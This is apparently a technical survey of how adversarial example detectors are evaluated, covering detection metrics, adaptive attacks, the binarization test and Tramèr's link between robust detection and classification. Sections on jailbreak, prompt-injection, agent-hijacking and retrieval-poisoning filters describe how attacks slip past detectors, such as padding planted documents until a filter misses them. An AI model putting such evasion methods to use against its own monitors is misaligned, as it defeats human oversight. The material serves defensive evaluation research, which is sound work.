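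Papers differ in which adversarial examples they count. Feldsar et al. and Granese et al. counted only those that fooled the classifier, while *Provable Adversarial Detection* divides the number of detected adversarial inputs by the total number of adversarial inputs. Every detector in its comparison struggled with one of its attacks, Gaussian blur. If the classifier still recognized many of the blurred images, some of the detectors' misses were harmless.

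Counting only successful attacks also makes the test set depend on the classifier. A more robust classifier resists the easier attacks, so its detector is tested only on the remaining ones. Two detectors paired with different classifiers may therefore be tested on quite different inputs, even with the same images and attack settings.

The "detected or correctly classified" rate includes the classifier's successes as well as the detector's. The hypothetical system would score 40% without any detector, so the detector adds 45 points to reach 85%. If a paper reports only the 85%, readers can't separate the two contributions.

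### Robust accuracy with detection

Only the last measure in the table penalizes a detector for rejecting clean images. Let F be the classifier and detector together, so that F(x) is either a class or ⊥, the symbol for a rejection. Robust accuracy with detection is the share of test images x, with correct class y, for which

F(x) = y, and F(x′) ∈ {y, ⊥} for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The system must accept the clean image and label it correctly. It may reject an altered version but must not accept it with a wrong label. A detector that rejects everything scores zero because it never accepts a clean image (F(x) = ⊥ for every clean x). In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) states the same measure as an error rate and uses it to prove a link between robust detection and robust classification.

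The words "for every x′" also cover attacks the tester did not run, so the 77% in the invented example is only an upper limit.

Papers often report results on clean and attacked images separately, so readers can work out only a range for the share of images that the system handles correctly both clean and attacked. If the system handles a share C of clean images correctly and a share R of attacked ones, that share lies between C + R − 1 and the smaller of C and R.

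### A detector that looks for inconsistent layers

These distinctions matter for the detector in *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025). It is based on the hypothesis that an attack causes unusually large changes at a few of a network's layers, while a harmless alteration affects the layers more evenly.

The detector combines two scores. For the first, small support networks reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer. Because these networks are trained on clean images, their errors on such images should be small and similar across layers. An adversarial image can produce much larger errors at one or two layers. The second score compares how much a slight transformation of the image changes the classifier's prediction with how much it changes the classifier's hidden features. A large change in prediction from a small change in features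 suggests an attack.

Yun and colleagues rank each of an image's two scores against those of clean images and convert the rank into a position on the normal distribution. They square the two positions and add them. A score at the median becomes 0, and one higher than about 97.7% of clean scores becomes 2, so an image with one of each gets 0² + 2² = 4. Squaring makes unusually low scores count as suspicious too.

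On CIFAR-10, PGD at a budget of 8/255 cut the undefended classifier's accuracy from 92.49% to zero. With the detector set to an FPR of 5%, the system detected or correctly classified 99.27% of the PGD examples and handled 88.70% of clean images correctly. Robust accuracy with detection against this one attack was therefore between 88.0% and 88.7%.

Raising the FPR to 50% increased the score on attacked images to 99.95%, but the system then handled only 48.70% of clean images correctly. Robust accuracy with detection would have fallen to about 48.7%, a drop that the score on attacked images doesn't reflect. AmI's published rates have the same limitation because they came from a test set without clean images.

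### Why a detector and a robust classifier don't simply add up

The PGD attack was not designed to evade the detector. Yun and colleagues also report results under an adaptive attack, using the detector with adversarially trained classifiers. The most robust of these classifiers labelled 55.88% of the attacked inputs correctly without the detector, and the detector's true positive rate over all attacked inputs was 73.03%.

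An attack gets through only if the classifier is wrong and the detector misses it. If these two events were independent, the system's success rate would be

1 − (1 − 0.5588) × (1 − 0.7303) = 1 − 0.4412 × 0.2697 = 88.10%.

The measured rate was 83.08%. The five-point gap means that 16.9% of attacks got through instead of 11.9%, an increase of more than 40%.

In the published figures, the detector raised the system's success rate from 55.88% to 83.08%, so 27.20% of all inputs were ones that the classifier got wrong and the detector caught. The classifier got 44.12% of inputs wrong, so the detector caught 27.20/44.12, or about 62%, of the attacks that fooled the classifier. It rejected 82% of the inputs that the classifier would have labelled correctly anyway. The detector's TPR of 73% is an average of these two rates, so it overstates the protection the detector added.

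The same calculation for the other two classifiers gives the opposite pattern:

| | Weakest classifier | Middle classifier | Strongest classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's own robust accuracy | 6.84% | 12.71% | 55.88% |
| TPR, all attacked inputs | 72.13% | 63.74% | 73.03% |
| TPR, inputs that fooled the classifier | 76% | 71% | 62% |
| TPR, inputs the classifier got right | 22% | 15% | 82% |
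| Success rate if independent | 74.03% | 68.34% | 88.10% |
| Measured success rate | 77.44% | 74.57% | 83.08% |

The independence assumption underestimated the robustness of the two weaker systems and overestimated that of the strongest. Yun and colleagues attribute the differences to dependence between the classifier's correctness and the detector's verdicts, but this doesn't explain their direction. Perhaps the images that still fool a robust classifier were already close to a decision boundary, so the attack could succeed while disturbing the layers very little. Three classifiers are too few to test this, but the results do show that multiplying two separately measured failure rates can give a combined rate that is too high or too low.

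The paper calls the attack behind these figures only "the reported adaptive attack", and gives no FPR beside the TPRs. It describes two adaptive attacks. The likelier candidate is an end-to-end version of PGD, since Yun and colleagues list it as the one they ran on an adversarially trained classifier. It searches for an altered image x′ that minimises

−C(x′, y) + λ × S(x′),

where C is the classification loss, S is the detector score and λ sets the importance of evading the detector. The attack takes 50 steps of 0.002 within an l∞ budget of 8/255. Converting scores to ranks leaves no useful gradient, so the attacker substitutes a straight-line approximation when working out each step.

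The other candidate, Orthogonal-PGD, has no λ to tune. It adjusts the direction of its steps so that progress towards fooling the classifier doesn't undo progress towards evading the detector, or vice versa.

With an ordinary classifier and an FPR of 5%, the classifier and detector together withstood the end-to-end attack on only 21% to 23% of images, depending on λ. In a separate test with an adversarially trained classifier, the figure was about 93%, well above the 83.08%. The 93% covers only images classified correctly before the attack, while Yun and colleagues define the measure behind the 83.08% over all attacked images. The different denominators could account for part of the gap, and a different threshold or classifier could account for the rest.

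### How a high AUROC can hide a low detection rate

AUROC equals the average TPR over all FPRs from 0% to 100%. FPRs below 5% make up only a twentieth of that average, though many systems would have to operate there. Two imaginary detectors illustrate the problem:

| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches nothing below an FPR of 5% and everything above it | 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
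| Catches 90% with no false alarms and scores the rest at random | 0.95 | 90.1% | 91% |

The first detector scores every adversarial input higher than 95% of benign inputs, but the remaining 5% of benign inputs score higher still. A threshold high enough to accept most of that 5% also accepts every adversarial input.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found a real case almost as extreme when they tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a chatbot produce content it would normally refuse. These detectors, like those in the other text studies below, look for malicious text rather than perturbed images, so we can infer little about image detectors from their detection rates. But scores, thresholds and error rates are related in the same way for both.

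One of the detectors, MTK, compares the activations a prompt causes inside the chatbot with those of 1,600 stored prompts, half harmless and half malicious. For one family of jailbreaks on the Llama-3 chatbot, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 but caught only 0.2% of them at a threshold meant to give a 5% FPR. On Llama-2, it caught 11.4% of the same family at a measured FPR of 5.4% and 100% at 7.6%. Nearly all of those jailbreaks had scores in a narrow band just below the threshold.

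Averaged over attacks, the four detectors that read the chatbots' internal signals caught at most 41.6% of jailbreaks at a nominal false positive rate of 1%, although average AUROCs reached 0.962.

Reporting TPR at a fixed low FPR avoids this problem, but the tester still has to choose the threshold fairly. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) evaluates detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads. It reports TPR at a 1% FPR because agents read far more harmless text than malicious text. It acknowledges that choosing the threshold for that rate on the harmless texts used in the test favours the detectors.

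### When attacks are rare

A low FPR matters even more when attacks are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are attacks, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also rejects 5% of the 99,900 benign inputs, or 4,995. The share of alarms that are real, called the precision, is

90 / (90 + 4,995) = 1.8%.

A higher TPR hardly helps. If the detector caught all 100 attacks, the precision would still be below 2%, because nearly all of the alarms come from benign inputs. The next table keeps the TPR at 90% and varies the other two numbers:

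| Attacks among all inputs | Precision at 5% FPR | Precision at 1% FPR | Precision at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94.7% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 15.4% | 47.6% | 90.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 8.3% | 47.4% |

Many detector tests use equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, as in the top row. Precision and accuracy from such a test are of very little use for predicting how a detector will perform in a system that is rarely attacked. TPR and FPR don't depend on the proportion of attacks, so they are safer to apply to such a system, as long as the kinds of input stay the same.

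Low FPRs are also hard to measure. A detector with a true FPR of 0.1% would reject about ten of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. If a tester counted ten, the 95% interval for the true FPR would run from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) shows how a detector's precision falls when attacks are rare. It tests detectors for another kind of text-based system, looking for signs that an attacker has taken control of an AI agent built on a large language model. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879 and a threshold intended to catch 80% of attacks. When 2% of cases were attacks, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every real one. At one attack per 1,000 cases, its estimated precision was 0.4%. If the detector did catch 80% of attacks, these figures imply an FPR of roughly 20%.

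A higher AUROC helped only a little. Another detector, with an AUROC of 0.936, had a precision of 23.8% when 2% of cases were attacks, but it caught only 68.2% of attacks instead of the intended 80%. Precision also depended heavily on which benign cases were included.

Whether a low precision is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. Asking someone to take a second photograph costs little, while sending every alarm to a human investigator may be impossible. Overall accuracy treats these situations alike. Yun and colleagues calculate it as

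(1 − p) × C + p × R,

where p is the probability that an input is an attack, and C and R are again the shares of clean and attacked images that the system handles correctly.

In their results for oblivious FGSM attacks, C was 91.77% and R was 71.43% with the detector at an FPR of 1%, compared with 92.49% and 25.75% without a detector. The detector therefore improves overall accuracy only if p, the share of inputs that are attacks, is more than about 1.5%. At one attack per 1,000 inputs, it lowers overall accuracy from 92.42% to 91.75%.

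The detector can still be useful, because the formula treats accepting an attack as no worse than losing a correct answer on a clean image. At one attack per 1,000, the detector is worth using if a successful attack is at least 16 times as bad as a lost answer. That could easily be true for a system that unlocks doors or approves payments.

### Thresholds set on unrepresentative data

All these calculations take the FPR as known, but it can rise well above its target on new kinds of benign input, as it did for SAEgis.

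Tehabsim and colleagues set the thresholds of jailbreak detectors for a 5% false positive rate (FPR) using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then tested the detectors on harmless prompts from real users in a collection called ToxicChat. The FPR of one detector, MTK, rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chatbot. On real prompts from a second collection, WildChat, the FPR was above 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and chatbot.

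Some of this could be chance, since 200 prompts give an imprecise threshold. But the researchers calculated that chance would rarely push the FPR above about 9%, and most combinations exceeded that. A more likely cause for MTK is that its stored harmless prompts include some from Dolly. Other Dolly prompts resemble them and get lower scores than real users' prompts, so the threshold is too low.

Setting the threshold on real prompts brought MTK's false positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but the detector then caught far fewer attacks. On Llama-2, its average true positive rate over twelve jailbreak families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. Much of the original detection rate came from rejecting more harmless prompts than intended. The attacks were also oblivious, meaning they were not designed to evade the detector.

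Yun and colleagues found the same problem with their image detector. They set its threshold for a 5% FPR using 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, then applied harmless alterations to other images:

| Benign images | FPR with the original threshold | FPR with a new threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5.58% | – |
| Brightness changed | 5.22% | 5.36% |
| Contrast changed | 4.68% | 4.50% |
| Blurred | 6.46% | 5.04% |
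| Random noise added | 35.00% | 5.22% |
| Pixelated | 78.78% | 4.88% |

The threshold carried over well to changes in brightness and contrast, but it would have rejected nearly four in five pixelated images. New thresholds, set on images with the same alteration, corrected the FPR every time. These results don't include the TPR at the new thresholds, and the experience with MTK suggests it could be much lower.

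A threshold can also fail because the attack changes while the benign data stay the same. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) studied text filters for systems that fetch documents and pass them to a language model. An attacker plants documents containing a false answer, and the filter tries to remove them before they reach the model.

The researchers trained their own filter, which caught every planted document in a medical collection. They then padded the planted documents with shuffled words to match the length of ordinary ones. The filter's AUROC was still 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of the padded documents at its existing threshold and 32.1% when the threshold was reset to an FPR of 5%.

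The filter had learned to give short documents higher scores, so padding the planted documents lowered their scores until nearly all fell below the threshold. Most still scored higher than ordinary documents, so the AUROC stayed high and a new threshold recovered much of the lost detections. But a defender would have to know about the padding before resetting the threshold. An attacker who tailored documents to this filter got 97.7% of them past it.

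Kumar and Sahaym also compared the intended and measured false positive rates (FPRs) of three published filters that they rebuilt. Two filters set for an FPR of 1% had measured rates of 10.3% and 0.3%, and the third, set for 10%, had a measured rate of 9.8%. The thresholds were based on documents fetched for only 20 questions per collection, so some error was to be expected. The researchers also surveyed 21 published evaluations of such defences, 12 of which gave no FPR for the threshold in use.

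## Checks on a reported robustness figure

An attack on a detector can fail because no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget or because the attack didn't find one, and the reported robustness figure is the same in both cases.

The simplest check is to remove the limit on how much the attack can change an image. An attacker could then replace the image with a photograph of something else, so an attack that still fails must be faulty. Many weak attacks also pass this check, because finding an adversarial example is easy when any change is allowed.

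### Planting a known adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a more demanding check called the binarization test. They modify the defended model so that every test image has at least one adversarial example within the budget, then run the original attack on the modified model. If the attack fails to find these examples, its failure against the real model is poor evidence of robustness.

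Most image classifiers have many layers that compute features, followed by a linear layer that turns those features into class scores. The test keeps the feature layers and replaces the linear one. For each image, the tester does the following:

1. Create altered versions of the image at random, usually 999 from inside the budget and one at its edge. The one at the edge is the planted example.
2. Compute the features of all these versions and of the original.
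3. Train a new linear layer to put the planted example in one class and everything else in another. Skip the image if the layer can't separate them perfectly.
4. Run the attack on this two-class model, and record whether it finds any input within the budget that falls in the planted example's class.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95 for a pass.

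Suppose the feature layers compute a single number, which lies between 2.0 and 2.6 for the original image and its 999 random versions and equals 3.0 for the planted example. The new layer might put the cut-off at 2.99. Random changes will rarely push the number that high, but a competent attack should, since the planted example shows it is possible. The test uses the real model's feature layers, so anything in them that obstructs the attack, such as a step with no useful gradient, also obstructs it in the test.

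With a cut-off of 2.7, many more inputs would count as adversarial and a weak attack might pass the test. The researchers therefore put the boundary very close to the planted example and check how often random guessing succeeds. They show the effect on a defence whose accuracy was 32.32% under PGD but only 0.71% under a better attack. Moving the boundary closer to the planted example lowered PGD's test score, while the better attack still scored 1.0. A test can also be so hard that even a good attack fails it.

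### Why detectors need an inverted test

In the regular test of a defence that includes a detector, the planted example must also pass the detector. The tester redraws the example until it does, leaving the detector unchanged.

However, the detector was designed for the original classifier and may accept almost every input in the new two-class problem, so an attack that ignores the detector could pass the test. To catch such attacks, Zimmermann and colleagues added an inverted test, in which the detector rejects the planted example. The attack succeeds only if it finds an input in the planted example's class that the detector also rejects. An attack that takes the detector into account should be able to make it either accept or reject an input.

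A short calculation shows why an oblivious attack can't pass both tests. Suppose it always changes the classifier's answer, and the detector rejects a share q of its examples. Then it scores

1 − q in the regular test and q in the inverted test.

The two scores add up to 1, so the lower one is at most 0.5 for any detector. If the detector rejects 5% of the examples, the attack scores 0.95 in the regular test and 0.05 in the inverted one. In practice, q will differ somewhat between the tests because they use different planted examples.

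ML-LOO, a detector from 2020, is a real case that comes close to this pattern. It measures how much each part of the input contributes to the prediction. Its designers had tested it with an attack that targeted only the classifier, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that this attack scored 0.26 in the regular test and 0.63 in the inverted one. They then wrote an attack that fooled the classifier while imitating the hidden features of a benign image. The new attack scored 0.99 and cut ML-LOO's robust accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

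### How the original and improved attacks scored

Zimmermann and colleagues applied their tests to thirteen published defences, three of them detectors, using 512 CIFAR-10 images for each. Other researchers had already broken eleven of the defences, and the team broke the remaining two, so all thirteen original evaluations had been too optimistic. The tests flagged eleven of these evaluations.

The worst score reported in the text was 0.04, for the attack on a 2021 defence by Sarkar and colleagues. The attack found an adversarial example for only one image in 25, although every image had one. It failed on the rest because a bug let some of the network's layers keep updating their statistics, which changed the model during the attack. Fixing the bug and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect score, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

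Two poor evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack moved images away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test can't detect this bug because the modified model makes no mistakes on the original images. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy and couldn't distinguish good attacks from bad ones.

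Four of the improved attacks failed the test even though they had broken the defences they targeted. One of these defences was a "honeypot" detector, whose designers build weaknesses into the network so that attacks follow a recognizable pattern. A low test score casts doubt on a claim of robustness, but it doesn't invalidate an attack that succeeded. In the honeypot case, the low score suggests that a stronger attack exists.

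All thirteen defences turned out to be weak, so the study can't show how often the test would reject a good attack on a robust defence. Defences that don't end in a linear layer also need their own version of the test, which may be difficult to construct for some designs.

### Steps, restarts and learning rates

A correctly written attack can still fail because of its settings. Suppose PGD takes 20 steps of 0.001 from the original image. It can change each pixel value by at most 0.02, so it never reaches the edge of an l∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. Restarts matter because PGD begins at a random point and may get stuck. If each run has a 30% chance of succeeding on a particular image, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

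1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%.

A tester who runs the attack once would probably count that image as robust.

Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) measured such effects in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, at a time when PGD and CW were the standard attacks. They also introduced an attack that starts from an image the model already assigns to another class and moves along the decision boundary towards the original image. Gradients tend to be more reliable near the boundary than far from it.

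The table compares the attacks on four models, after the researchers tried many settings for each. A lower number means a stronger attack. The budgets differ between models, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Model | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under new l∞ attack | Median l2 change, CW | Median l2 change, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 60.1% | 49.1% | 3.24 | 1.15 |
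| MNIST, provable defence | 76.5% | 69.5% | 2.78 | 1.62 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 57.1% | 57.0% | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 51.0% | 37.0% | 0.14 | 0.13 |

On the adversarially trained MNIST model, CW made changes almost three times as large as necessary, so testing with CW alone would have made the model look much more robust than it was. The choice of attack hardly mattered on the CIFAR-10 model, so checking an attack only on that model would not have revealed the problem on MNIST.

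Brendel and colleagues measured how much attack performance drops when testing is less thorough. Their baseline was the best result for each image over eight settings and five repetitions of 1,000 steps. Using one setting instead of eight reduced performance by only about 4%. Using one setting and one repetition reduced it by 15% to 19%, with similar reductions for PGD, CW and the new attack.

CW was also sensitive to its settings. Using the same settings for every model reduced its performance by a further 16%. Changing its learning rate, which controls the size of its steps, by a factor of ten from the best value cut its performance by almost half, and larger errors made it useless. PGD was less sensitive but also became much weaker if the learning rate was too small. CW often needed several hundred steps to get close to its best result, while the new l2 attack needed only 10 to 20.

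AutoAttack, which appeared the following year, removed much of this tuning for ordinary classifiers by fixing the settings in advance. Attacks on detectors still need tuning, because the best balance between fooling the classifier and lowering the detector score differs between detectors. A tester can at least keep adding steps, restarts and weightings until the detection rate stops falling, but it may stop because the attack is optimizing the wrong objective.

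### Turning a detector into a classifier

Readers can also check a claim without running any attack. Tramèr proved that if a detector is robust at some distance, then a classifier robust at half that distance exists, so a reader can compare a detector's claimed robustness with what the best classifiers achieve at half the distance.

Let F be a classifier and detector together, and suppose F is robust on an image x at distance ε. This means that F gives x its correct class y, and that it either rejects every other input within ε of x or gives it class y. Now build a classifier H that never rejects anything. Given an input z, H works as follows:

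1. Run F on z. If F accepts z, return the class it gives.
2. If F rejects z, search all the inputs within ε/2 of z for one that F accepts, and return that input's class.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

H correctly classifies every z within ε/2 of x. If F accepts z, the class must be y, because z is within ε of x. If F rejects z, the search in step 2 can't come up empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and F accepts it. The search may find some other input w instead. But the triangle inequality states that going from x to w directly is never longer than going through z, so

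d(x, w) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, w) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

Since w is within ε of x and F accepts it, its class must be y, and H returns the right answer.

For example, suppose each input is a single number instead of an image. F labels inputs from 0 to 1 "dog" and inputs from 9 to 10 "cat", and rejects everything in between. For a dog at 0, F is robust at a distance of 8. If an attacker moves the input to 4, F rejects it, and H searches from 0 to 8. F accepts only dogs in that range, so H outputs "dog". If the attacker could move the input to 5, the search would run from 0 to 10 and might find a cat. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

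H is robust at ε/2 on every image where F is robust at ε. So if a system has 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255, there is a classifier with at least 90% robust accuracy at 4/255.

Conversely, a classifier C that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an input z if C gives a different class to anything within ε/2 of z. If C is robust on an image x, it gives the correct class to everything within ε/2 of x, so the detector accepts x. If an attacker found a z within ε of x that the detector accepted with a wrong class, C would have to give that wrong class to everything within ε/2 of z. But the midpoint between x and z is within ε/2 of both, so C would have to give it both the correct class and the wrong one, which is impossible.

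This second construction can lower accuracy on clean images, because the detector may reject any clean image on which C is not robust. If C is 95% accurate on clean images but robust on only 79%, the resulting system handles 79% of clean images correctly.

### What the theorem leaves open

The classifier H is far too slow to use. At a distance of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take about nine levels, which gives roughly 10²⁹³¹ inputs to search. A strong detector is therefore consistent with the lack of equally robust practical classifiers, because robust detection could in principle be computationally easy even if robust classification is hard.

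Tramèr doubts this because the known obstacle to robust classification seems to be a shortage of data. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but it does much worse on new ones. H needs no data beyond what the detector used, so a strong detector would mean that existing data is enough, given unlimited computation during classification. Nobody knows how to use extra computation to get such an improvement. This is a good reason for suspicion, but Tramèr acknowledges that the question is open.

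The theorem also applies only to worst-case figures. If a detector catches 99% of ordinary PGD examples, the theorem implies nothing about classifiers, because another attack might get past the detector every time. The theorem also requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, and the usual measure for adversarial patches, the number of neighbouring pixels changed, does not obey it.

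### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr took the published results of 14 detectors as if they were worst-case figures and compared them with the best robust classifiers of 2021. Few of the papers reported robust accuracy with detection directly, so he often had to calculate a lower bound:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (FPR + missed attacks + clean error).

Clean error is the share of unaltered images that the classifier mislabels. The bound subtracts all three rates in full. Some images may count towards more than one rate, so a paper's real claim could be stronger than the bound.

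The results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied the existence of a classifier more robust than any Tramèr knew of. The table shows some of these 12 detectors.

| Detector | Dataset | Budget | Claimed, with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | l2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | MNIST | l2, 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | l2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
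| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | l2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | l∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| *The Odds are Odd* | CIFAR-10 | l∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Feature Squeezing | ImageNet | l2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |

Miller and colleagues claimed 75% robustness for their detector at an l2 budget of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that budget, 1.45. The best classifier reached 30% there, so Miller and colleagues had either made a large, unreported advance in robust classification or overestimated their detector's robustness.

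The detector by Raghuram and colleagues is more surprising because its designers did use an adaptive attack. On CIFAR-10, their classifier mislabelled 5% of clean images, and their detector missed at most 19% of attacks at an FPR of up to 20%. The bound is

1 − (0.05 + 0.19 + 0.20) = 56%

at a budget of 4, which implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2. The best available had 10%.

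The MNIST result fails an even simpler check. The budget of 8.9 is larger than the average distance between an MNIST image and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could often replace a "3" with a real "8", which no detector should reject. But the detector apparently missed at most 5% of attacks at an FPR of up to 20%, so the attack used in the test must have failed to find such replacements.

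One ImageNet detector's claim of 7% exceeded the best classifier's figure by only 2 percentage points, which is weak grounds for suspicion. A detector that passes the check may still not be robust. *The Odds are Odd* passed, but the 2020 re-evaluation of thirteen defences had already broken it.

Stronger classifiers have appeared since, but the most robust one listed in *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) is still less accurate under attack than two of the detector results imply. The paper lists ten CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and the most robust reaches 71.07% at an l∞ budget of 8/255. Its accuracy can't be higher at larger budgets, because they include every attack that a smaller one allows. The Mahalanobis result implies 81% at 10/255, and another detector's results imply 80% at 13/255. None of the ten classifiers is newer than 2023, so more robust ones may exist.

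The check also works on newer detectors. The layer-based detector by Yun and colleagues (2025) had about 88% robust accuracy with detection against ordinary PGD at 8/255. If that held against every attack, it would imply a classifier with 88% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 79% for the best classifier of 2021. This gap alone was reason to suspect that a stronger attack would succeed, and the designers' own adaptive attack on an ordinary classifier did succeed for most images.

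Certified defences, whose robustness figures come with a mathematical proof, fit the theorem well. The best certified classifier in the review had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice those distances, the figures were 33% and 32%. These are only two comparisons, but they suggest that being able to reject inputs roughly doubles the distance at which a defence reaches a given robust accuracy, and adds little more.

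### Re-testing defences with language models

Designing a good attack takes an expert considerable time, so many published defences never get an independent test. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured whether language-model agents, which can write, run and revise code, could design such attacks.

The researchers found 211 suitably varied papers with public code, but could reproduce the defences from only 46 after a few hours' work on each. Outdated software libraries and missing instructions caused most of the failures. These 46 papers gave 51 implementations, and the researchers added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course. An agent was counted as breaking a defence if its attack cut the model's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean images.

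| Model behind the agent | Published defences broken | Course exercises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 to 9 of 51 | 18 of 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11 of 51 | 13 of 24 |

The figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a range because the paper gives different counts. Both agents did far better on the exercises, which contain the same kinds of defence in clean, short code. Exercise scores did not reliably predict performance on real defences, since the agent that did better on one set did worse on the other.

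The agents had to complete four steps: run the defence, make it differentiable so that it has usable gradients, attack it with FGSM, and extend that attack to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 of the published defences. By the researchers' partly subjective count, it couldn't run 20 of them properly and couldn't get usable gradients from another nine. It never got as far as a meaningful attack on those 29, so its failure to break a defence is almost no evidence that the defence is robust.

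Even a perfect agent would probably not break all 51 defences, because the collection includes adversarially trained classifiers, and the best of these keep more than half of their accuracy under the strongest known attacks. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, an old software library, because they kept calling functions that version doesn't have. These failures are therefore not evidence that the 16 defences are robust.

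These models date from early 2025 or before, and language models have since become much better at programming, so the rates are probably out of date. Each attempt cost about $0.51 to $3.74, depending on the model. At that price, an agent is worth trying on any new defence because a successful attack is easy to verify, though a failed attempt is little evidence that the defence is robust.

### What Auto-ART automates

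Auto-ART, the software that Talluri describes in the 2026 preprint, takes a more conventional approach. It contains more than 50 ready-made attacks and selects which to run, partly using a record of earlier attacks. It first checks for signs of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients don't point towards them. It then attacks the model under several norms, reports the average and worst results, and gives a pass or fail against thresholds the user can set.

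Testing several norms is useful because robustness under one often doesn't carry over to another. Across the ten RobustBench classifiers, robust accuracy was on average 23.5 percentage points lower under the worst norm than under l∞, the norm they were trained for.

The masking check is less convincing. Talluri reports that it detects 92% of cases, which is 11 of 12 models known to mask their gradients. Talluri also used those 12 models to choose the main threshold, so the figure is biased by tuning. Even without that bias, a sample this small gives a 95% confidence interval from about 62% to nearly 100%.

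The main signal, the average size of the gradient, is also an odd choice. Auto-ART treats a value above 0.1 as suspicious, so a model whose gradients have vanished would score close to zero and would not be flagged, although vanishing gradients are a common reason for attacks to fail. Two other signals might still catch it. One is a large difference between the results of white-box and black-box attacks, which can expose misleading gradients because many black-box attacks don't use gradients. The other is how much the gradient changes when the tester adds a little noise.

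Auto-ART also ranks models quickly without attacking them, using a score that compares the distances between classes in the network's features with the distances within each class. Its rankings of the ten classifiers agreed well with AutoAttack's, with a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. But Talluri set the score's cut-offs using the same ten classifiers, and warns that the settings may need adjusting for other data and models.

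The experiments tested classifiers, not adversarial example detectors, so they don't show whether Auto-ART can evaluate a detector. Many detectors use votes, ranks or hard thresholds, which have no useful gradient, and Talluri notes that the masking signal is less informative for such components. A tester would still have to find smooth substitutes for these components, choose an attack objective for fooling the classifier and detector together, and decide which changes a real attacker could make. If the resulting attack failed, the tester could plant an adversarial example to check whether the attack could succeed.

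## One detector under several tests

The published CIFAR-10 scores for the full version of SFAD, which has four selection heads, range from 13.9% to 100%. All the tests had an intended FPR of 10% and an attacker who did not know that the detector existed. They differed in the attack, its budget, the network the attacker used to create the examples, and how results were counted.

Aldahdooh and colleagues released the paper in March 2021 as *Selective and Features based Adversarial Example Detection*. They revised it in June and retitled it *Revisiting Model's Uncertainty and Confidences for Adversarial Example Detection*, and a journal version followed in 2022. The main PGD figures are the same in the March and June versions, but one result for another attack changed.

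### Three counts of the same attacks

The paper's main score, which it calls "Total", is the "detected or correctly classified" rate. Another table covers only the attacks that fooled the classifier. If T is the total and A is the classifier's own accuracy on the attacked images, the share of successful attacks that SFAD catches is

1 − (1 − T) / (1 − A).

For the CW attack on CIFAR-10, T is 90.02% and A is 20.95%. Of all the attacked images, 79.05% therefore fooled the classifier, and SFAD missed 9.98%. It caught 1 − 9.98/79.05, or 87.4%, of the successful attacks. The paper's figure is 87.38%.

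The next table compares the counts for three attacks. Spatial transformation rotates and shifts the image. The last column comes from the researchers' table comparing SFAD with other detectors.

| Attack | Classifier correct without SFAD | Rejected | Total | Successful attacks caught | Comparison table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 20.95% | 69.93% | 90.02% | 87.38% | 87.68% |
| DeepFool | 4.79% | 88.45% | 89.80% | 89.33% | 89.57% |
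| Spatial transformation | 52.58% | 72.54% | 96.57% | 92.76% | 92.90% |

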